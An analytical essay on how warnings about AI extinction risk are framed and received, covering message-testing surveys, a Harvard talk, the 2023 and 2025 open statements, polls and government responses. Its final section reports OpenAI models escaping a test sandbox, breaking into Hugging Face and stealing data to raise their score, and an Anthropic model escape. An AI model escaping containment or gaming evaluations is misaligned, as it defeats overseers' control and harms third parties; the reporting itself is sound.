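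To test their advice, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

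Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. The messages about children all did about equally well, so the theme's rank did not depend on a single strong message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

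These results show which of the six themes people preferred, but a low rank doesn't show that a theme is ineffective, because a forced ranking always puts something last. Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" therefore goes further than their method allows. They could have tested this by including a comparison group that saw no message. They also relied on people's own judgement of what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, which people are not very good at predicting.

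Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that better messages on mental health might do well, but they don't say the same about existential risk. A skilled writer might write a much better message about extinction than the three they tested.

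A message about jobs may be the most compelling one and still lead people to retrain rather than protest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer. They tended to see retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

In June 2025, before the message test, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. So about as many people say they worry about losing control as about losing jobs, but when people had to choose what would make them act, far more chose jobs than existential risk. Similarly, most people in the American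 polls were concerned about human survival, but hardly any voted on it.

Critics accuse people who fear extinction from AI of drawing attention away from present harms, but here some of those people recommend talking about present harms to reduce the risk of extinction. This might work, since laws that force companies to test and disclose would help with both. But voters who are angry about how chatbots affect children will want laws about that, and a legislature could pass all of those laws without addressing the development of superhuman AI.

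### An evening at Harvard

Headlines and one-line messages leave out the reasons for a warning, but an audience at Harvard heard them for about an hour on 11 March 2026. Soares talked about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

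Kestin and Soares asked the same questions before and after the event and could match the answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

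In the audience, 93% already agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there was little room for that share to rise. It rose to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. For comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a YouGov poll in July 2023. The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%.

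| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard least raised their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The remaining person had heard nothing. The self-described experts' estimates fell, but there were only ten experts, and two of them account for the fall. Kestin and Soares are right not to make much of it. Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how much they had heard. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the experts.

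Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which could have created part of this pattern. Someone who has just heard a surprising argument may conclude that they knew very little about the subject before, while someone who heard nothing surprising may remember knowing it all along. Asking the question on the first form would have avoided this.

The study had no control group of people who wanted to attend and answered the questions twice, an hour apart, without hearing the talk in between. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because very little else happens to people in a lecture hall in an hour, so it's fair to credit the evening with most of the change. But the study can't show what about the evening changed their minds. It could have been the arguments, the speaker's manner or the mood of a room full of people who were already worried. Some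 people may have raised their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to see, although the forms were anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first form, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the measured average change is too high. Soares, who gave the talk, also has an interest in the result.

The study shows that some people who are curious about the subject, but don't yet know much about it, become more worried when they hear the case for worry along with some objections. Nobody knows whether the change lasted even a day, and people who would never choose to go to such a talk might find it annoying. The study doesn't test the distraction claim, because the forms had no questions about present harms.

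Headlines, by comparison, had a small effect on the public, and the short warnings in Field's survey hardly affected AI researchers. An hour of argument would plausibly have a larger effect than a paragraph, but nobody has tested both on the same kind of audience.

### Whether talk of inevitability makes people give up

None of these studies tests how people respond to the central claim of the tidal-wave picture, that AI is coming whatever people decide. A simple experiment could give two groups the same facts about superhuman AI, then tell one group that nobody can stop it and the other that people can still decide whether and how to build it. Both groups would then say whether they support regulation and whether they think people like them can make any difference. Any gap between their answers would be a framing effect in the strict sense, caused by the presentation alone. (The headlines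 in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments differed in content, so those experiments measured something broader.) Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment like this.

The nearest experiment varied when AI would arrive. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that, according to experts, AI could replace workers in many professions by 2026. Others read the same forecast for 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which gives the abstract of their paper, the 2,440 participants were not generally more concerned when the date was closer. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

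In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the most distant arrival date for AI, 2060, clearly raised people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found this date more believable than the claim that such AI was almost there. If so, a warning can be less persuasive if it is too urgent, at least to people who haven't seen any sign of the danger. The experiment took place in early 2024, and a close date would probably sound more believable now, after another two and a half years of progress.

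The experiment is useful evidence against the idea that people will demand action once they see how near the wave is, which is roughly what Amodei hopes for. It is weaker evidence about fatalism, because all three forecasts treated AI's arrival as something that would happen, and no group read that people could prevent it. The forecasts were also about unemployment, which people can survive.

Menon and Zhang's result is also useful for interpreting ordinary surveys. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that Americans who saw AI as riskier in 2023 were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it. This correlation doesn't establish that a frightening message increases support for regulation, since Menon and Zhang's messages increased worry without changing policy opinions.

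Opinions on AI policy can change, however. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that messages about AI's environmental benefits reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Perhaps people had less settled views about AI and the environment than about AI and unemployment.

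The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, has looked more directly at the feeling of powerlessness. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that many Americans see AI as opposed to humans and much more independent of them than it is. In interviews and focus groups, researchers gave people a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not aware or conscious as humans are. Some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, but after reading the definition they began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. On this basis, the institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to separate AI from human intelligence because doing so "reduces fatalism and fear".

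The evidence for this advice is thin. The focus groups had 36 participants in total, and the two rounds of interviews had 50 each. None of them had a control group, and people in focus groups often notice what the organisers would like to hear. The institute also ran three larger survey experiments, with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists the questions, which include whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". That question measures people's sense of collective power over bias, not over superhuman AI. Some of the messages described a better future that people could create together, and others only criticised how companies behave now. Adding a message that called AI unstoppable would have come close to the missing experiment.

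A worse problem is that the definition reassures people by telling them AI isn't conscious, when the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on consciousness. It is a good answer to fears based on *The Terminator*, but it gives people worried about what MIRI describes no reason to feel reassured. The institute promoting the definition wants to direct attention to bias and injustice, and says the definition pushes existential fears "to the background". This reverses the distraction claim, because a message about present harms is meant to reduce concern about extinction.

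Psychologists have studied frightening messages about other subjects for decades. According to a theory the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who see or hear such a message judge how serious the danger is and whether they can do anything about it. They act if they think they can, but if the danger seems great and they feel powerless, they deal with the fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. In a 2009 study of climate change images in Britain, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole similarly found that dramatic pictures of disaster made the issue seem important but left people feeling that they could do little about it.

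In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many experiments, mostly on health, and found that frightening messages generally worked. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do, but the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. A frightening message that doesn't tell people what to do is therefore probably weak, but there is less reason to think it backfires.

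This research applies only partly to AI. A smoker can stop smoking, and a person worried about the climate can insulate a house, but nobody can make superhuman AI safer by changing their own habits. People can act only through politics, so their response to a warning depends on whether they think governments and voters together can achieve anything. Climate change is therefore a closer comparison than smoking, although people can see floods and fires for themselves but have never seen a superhuman AI take control.

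If Witte's theory does apply, Noonan's version of the tsunami is close to the worst possible message, because it describes a huge danger and no way to escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban, so their warning should move more people to act, as long as their audience believes that governments could enforce one. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who said he could do nothing about AI, fits the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues heard the same thing from people who saw technological change as something that happens to them. But Theusch and these people may have felt powerless long before anybody warned them about AI.

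Legislators are a different audience and matter more for policy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines a series of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often implied that nobody could prevent AI's development. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush without rules. The paper concludes that his belief in inevitability led him to think legislation could not slow or meaningfully shape AI. *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of Google's delivery drones, similarly argues that governments and communities lose power when they accept and repeat claims that technology is unstoppable.

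Hearings can't show what caused a senator's opinion. Blumenthal may have judged for himself that rival companies would not stop. Two months after that hearing, he and a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, still proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most powerful models. He seems to have treated AI as unstoppable when the question was a pause, but as controllable through licensing.

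## Two open statements, in 2023 and 2025, and what governments did

In May 2023, several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. European leaders quoted it within months, though much of what they announced alongside it was already under way. In October 2025, a far more varied group called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which no government has adopted.

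### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, was a forerunner of both statements. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. They also wanted new regulators, oversight of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm that AI causes. They thought society could still choose to hold back AI, as it had held back human cloning and eugenics. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

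Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Two months later he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which didn't mention a pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

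More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at the launch, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Professors from Chinese universities signed too, but none of Meta's leaders did. The centre wanted to make it easier to talk about the gravest dangers and to show how many experts took them seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the sentence named no measures and nobody responsible for taking them. That is probably why so many people could agree on it, since a chief executive could sign without promising to do anything differently.

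The sentence also leaves open whether superhuman AI is inevitable or a choice. It compares AI to pandemics, which can start without anyone deciding to start them, and to nuclear war, which someone has to start. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre called for guardrails and new institutions but did not suggest that anyone refrain from building more advanced systems.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is much more definite than the 2023 statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as something companies aim to build within a decade, which implies that it is a project people could stop.

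More than 700 public figures had signed the 2025 statement by its launch on 22 October, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The count later passed 70,000, but the breadth of the early list is more significant than the total because anyone could sign.

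| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Request | Six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Priority for reducing the risk | Prohibition until experts agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Who should act | Laboratories, or else governments | Not stated | Not stated |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Not in the announcement's list |
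| Superhuman AI | A choice | Left open | A choice |

The absence of the three chief executives is unsurprising, because a prohibition would stop work their companies are racing to finish. Some of their staff have since supported a measure short of a prohibition. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

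Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and signed both statements, said the 2025 text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is milder than the text, which calls for a "prohibition" and would make a company wait for public support even after it had satisfied every scientist. The text also gives no way to tell when the conditions have been met. For example, it doesn't specify whether "broad consensus" means 60% of AI researchers or 95%, or who would count them.

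### What the polls asked

Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the exact wording of the 2023 statement on 2 and 3 June, days after its release. It recruited 2,407 adults through the website Prolific, told them only that the survey was about current attitudes, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. A YouGov poll in July, which covered voters rather than all adults, put agreement at 70%.

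Rethink Priorities paid for its own poll and published it on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. But it warned that people who agree with the sentence may not support any particular policy, and that most Americans (68%) still worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

It also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and 13% of people said zero. In April, when the same organisation asked people to choose from answers in words, 66% said extinction from AI was "not at all likely". Few people can have changed their minds in two months, so asking for a percentage probably raised the answers, as it seems to have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

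The 2025 poll did not test the wording of the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, and released the results with the statement. The institute had a clear stake in the results because it was about to demand a prohibition that depended on public opinion.

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first read that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at almost every mental task, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The summary of benefits and risks is fair to both sides, but the claim about speed is made by people worried about AI, and many others dispute it.

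The main result was that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI. Of all respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would accept it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% would let companies go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 64% correctly. In its press release, however, the institute wrongly attributes to all 64% the view that development should wait for scientific agreement, even though this group includes the people who would never allow it.

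Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. That group includes people with no opinion and the roughly 11% of respondents who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business.

Respondents supported specific policies at high rates but did not distinguish much between them. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Regulation "like software", which sounds fairly light, was more popular than the pause, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. Those respondents probably wanted somebody to take some kind of action.

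The poll's most useful finding is that 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed under current conditions, although 64% didn't want it to be. Only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. At least 31% must therefore have opposed it and expected it anyway. They are much like Noonan's crowd on the beach, except that they still object.

People who scored highest on a test of what AI can do were more likely than the lowest scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% versus 54%) and also more likely not to support it (72% versus 49%). This is mild evidence against the fear that people who think superhuman AI is coming will give up on controlling it, but it compares different groups, so it can't show how someone would react to being told that AI is unstoppable. The test also gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a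 high score partly reflects familiarity with the safety argument.

### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

Events in 2023 followed one another so closely that it is easy to credit the extinction statement with all of them.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |
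| Early June | Britain announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the statement to the European Parliament |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes it and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1 and 2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

The statement did change how a very senior politician talked about AI. In her annual address, von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole sentence and said there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that the Commission's 2021 list of AI risks had not mentioned the collapse of society.

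There is much less evidence that it changed what she did. The first policy she mentioned was the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed. She then called for an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models. The warning may have influenced her call for a panel, but the offer of supercomputers would, if anything, speed AI up. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite her speech as a sign that the catastrophic narrative is "materializing in policy decisions", but the speech alone shows only that she repeated that narrative.

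The British summit originated at least partly in private meetings. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak and the three chief executives discussed "existential threats" six days before the statement. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the executives told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit, an idea that a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018. The statement then gave Sunak a public reason to act. He said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*) and announced the summit soon afterwards.

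Others gave different explanations. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that British politicians had been "asleep at the wheel" until the pause letter in March. He was critical of Britain's approach, so he was not neutral. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Both remarks appear in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), along with the critics' view that Sunak was courting technology companies. These motives could all have played a part, but if White is right, Sunak chose the subject as much to avoid overlap with the G7 as out of fear.

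The best evidence of influence is for the AI Safety Institute. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the statement and said that when the biggest developers give such warnings, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the institute as part of that action. A politician's stated reason may not be his real one, but Sunak at least cited the statement in arguing for the policy. However, the institute made permanent an existing taskforce, which had £100 million before the statement was published.

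Sunak did not treat superhuman AI as a tidal wave. He told people not to lose sleep over it, called loss of control one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". His criticism is too harsh, because a government that can test AI systems has a better basis for rules later. However, Britain's AI Safety Institute had no clear power to make companies submit their models.

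At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its mention of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments also backed a scientific report led by Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and agreed to hold more summits. The Institute for Government thought this was close to the most anyone could have expected. Within two years, seven more countries had set up AI safety institutes.

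The statement probably helped Sunak justify these steps and may have made other governments more willing to attend, but its effect can't be separated from the influence of the executives who signed it and lobbied him in person. ChatGPT had also alarmed politicians independently of the statement and the lobbying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more likely, but acknowledges that greater concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy.

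### The turn in Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments shifted their attention away from existential risk. Brookings approved because it thought more urgent problems deserved the money. It based its approval on the belief that AI was nowhere near doing AI research, and that belief now looks wrong.

In Britain, the change had begun before Paris. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 he spoke to the cabinet of the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. Its ministers were struggling with spending cuts, which gave them an obvious reason to be more interested in AI's potential economic gains than in its dangers. New Statesman (2026) dates the government's commitment to AI from that meeting.

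Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes what followed. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and it later stayed out of two rounds of joint testing with other countries. The other members of the international network of institutes rejected the two governments' proposal to rename the network.

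The refusal to sign is weak evidence that governments turned away from extinction risk, since inclusion and sustainability are different subjects. Much of what Rachovitsa says officials removed also concerned AI's present harms. The British institute deleted references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material, and American officials told partner scientists to stop listing "AI fairness" among their skills. If talk of extinction had been crowding out concern about bias, that concern should have grown when the talk faded. Instead, governments lost interest in both, most likely because of new leaders and the race for growth.

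The summits continued, Bengio's report still appears, and Britain's institute kept its testing staff. Any lasting effect of the extinction statement is more likely to be found in these efforts than in what politicians say, which changed within sixteen months of Bletchley.

The superintelligence statement has had no comparable success with governments. In March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, but on companion chatbots and training for crisis counsellors. Accepting the institute's help on present harms doesn't necessarily mean he accepts its view of superintelligence.

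### A book with "if" in its title

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, about five weeks before the superintelligence statement. The title is a conditional warning, addressed partly to officials who could stop anyone from building superintelligence. The book's campaign has included a website with answers to readers' questions and talks such as the one at Harvard, which made many listeners more worried.

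The website's page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* says that "an increasing number already have" and quotes them. One American politician called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another said the race to be first in AI may be "the race to be the first to lose control".

The politicians made these remarks before the book came out, many of them in the summer of 2025, so the remarks aren't evidence that it had any effect. Politicians in both American parties were already talking this way, sometimes for reasons of their own. The one who refused to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines" was objecting, on states' rights grounds, to a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

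It is hard to find an elected official who changed position because of the book. In Britain, there is more direct evidence for a different campaign, run by ControlAI, which wants an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes its meetings with lawmakers. Roughly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting did so afterwards. That share excludes anyone who signed ControlAI's statement without a meeting, so the support clearly came after the meetings. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction may already be partly persuaded. ControlAI's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, also partly credits outside causes, including harms from AI that had become harder to ignore.

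On 8 January 2026, the House of Lords debated how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who opened the debate, called this "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In his question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, rather than the book or the statements. The MI5 head had warned of a future risk from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax is unelected, and a question in the Lords is not binding. Still, his choice suggests that a warning from the head of a security service may be more useful to a politician than one from a campaigner.

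### The charge of technopanic

A technopanic is an outbreak of public fear out of proportion to the danger a new technology poses. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in 2013 that such fear leads people to inflate threats, and that lawmakers then demand proof of safety before anyone may try something new. The harm is easy to overlook because people don't notice the absence of a medicine that was never developed. Germany provided a good example of what worries him when it closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 while still burning coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity.

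In American politics the charge is now mostly about money and motives. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the foundation Open Philanthropy of funding much of the alarm. A spokesperson replied in Fortune (2025) that the foundation values technological progress, and that leaders of both parties share its concern about "unprecedented risks". Campaigners and their opponents both spend money on publicity. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, is among the backers of political funds that attack the safety movement as "doomers".

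Up to 2025, extreme warnings mostly did not produce restrictive rules, contrary to what Thierer's argument implies. Sunak quoted the extinction statement but declined to regulate. The AI Act came from earlier work. The clearest case in Thierer's favour is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

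The superintelligence statement is much closer to what Thierer fears, since it would forbid a technology until its developers had satisfied both scientists and the public. Its supporters reply that people could still build other AI, such as systems to find drugs or design batteries. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed it, said there was "simply no need" to go further. This answers only part of the objection, because some benefits might require superhuman AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it.

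The disagreement depends largely on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction and on whether future generations count, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superhuman AI would halve that number, so that a five-year prohibition would mean 150 million more deaths. If five more years of safety research lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%, that would save 160 million of the eight billion people alive, on average, which is slightly more than the deaths caused by the delay. The prohibition would cause more deaths than it prevented if it lowered the risk by only one percentage point, but it would clearly be worth it if it lowered the risk by three, or if future generations count as well. People who warn of technopanic tend to assume that the risk is tiny or that waiting won't reduce it, and their conclusion depends on one of those assumptions.

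Thorstad makes the complaint more carefully. He thinks that so much concern among governments should rest on an equally strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking isn't strong enough yet. This is a persuasive objection to a prohibition, which would be very costly if the danger turned out to be imaginary. It is less persuasive against Sunak's institute, which cost little by government standards and could help find out whether the danger is real.

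Landau-Taylor (2025) makes almost the opposite objection in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that the people who fear AI have so far only accelerated its development. Anthropic's reason for existing, that careful developers should be among the leaders, gives him some support. Warnings of extinction have produced few binding rules, but they helped persuade some very capable people to start an AI company.

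## The alarm of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Two weeks later, President Trump told the United Nations that AI was a race and that he would not hold it back. Members of Congress had introduced several bills by then, but none seems to have passed by early December.

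### The break-in at Hugging Face

Washington was already nervous because of an incident in July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran in an isolated environment with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved programs. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the company's other systems and then the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that helped them get a higher score.

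Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. The agents had taken thousands of actions over a weekend. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents on its internal coding platform but did not, by default, monitor models under evaluation.

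The incident supports part of the argument for existential risk. The models' narrow aim was to get a high test score, and they broke into other computers because doing so served that aim. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But nothing suggests that they sought lasting power, and the damage was limited.

Ordinary security failures were also to blame. Heidy Khlaaf, a former nuclear plant safety auditor who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that an environment connected to a download service isn't really sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but poor isolation doesn't explain why the models looked for a way out. OpenAI's late-August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers both the gaps in its safeguards and misalignment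 in training.

No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

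The same employee told Booth that similar escapes had been "happening for a while" inside the company. In April, Anthropic had disclosed an escape by one of its own models, which it discovered when a researcher received an email that the model should not have been able to send.

### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

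The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems.

Parts of Coxon's post resemble the tidal-wave framing. He predicted that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems" able to "hack anything" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But he ended by asking lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. That excuse applies Anthropic's reason for existing to the individual employee, and Coxon was asking his colleagues to stop believing it.

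A junior employee's account of what senior people privately fear would normally be weak evidence, but this one became much stronger when some of those people confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried.

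Coxon and Hubinger made different claims that are easy to confuse, and neither said there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, but Coxon gave no probability, and the word "could" applies to a one-in-a-thousand chance as well as an even one. Hubinger gave a probability, but with a deadline of about 2036.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the AI Impacts survey of 2022, but that survey's questions included permanent disempowerment and had no ten-year limit. The LEAP panel is a better comparison. Its median expert, assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to a worse outcome in less than half the time, so he is far more worried than most experts. But Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the estimate was "not unreasonable".

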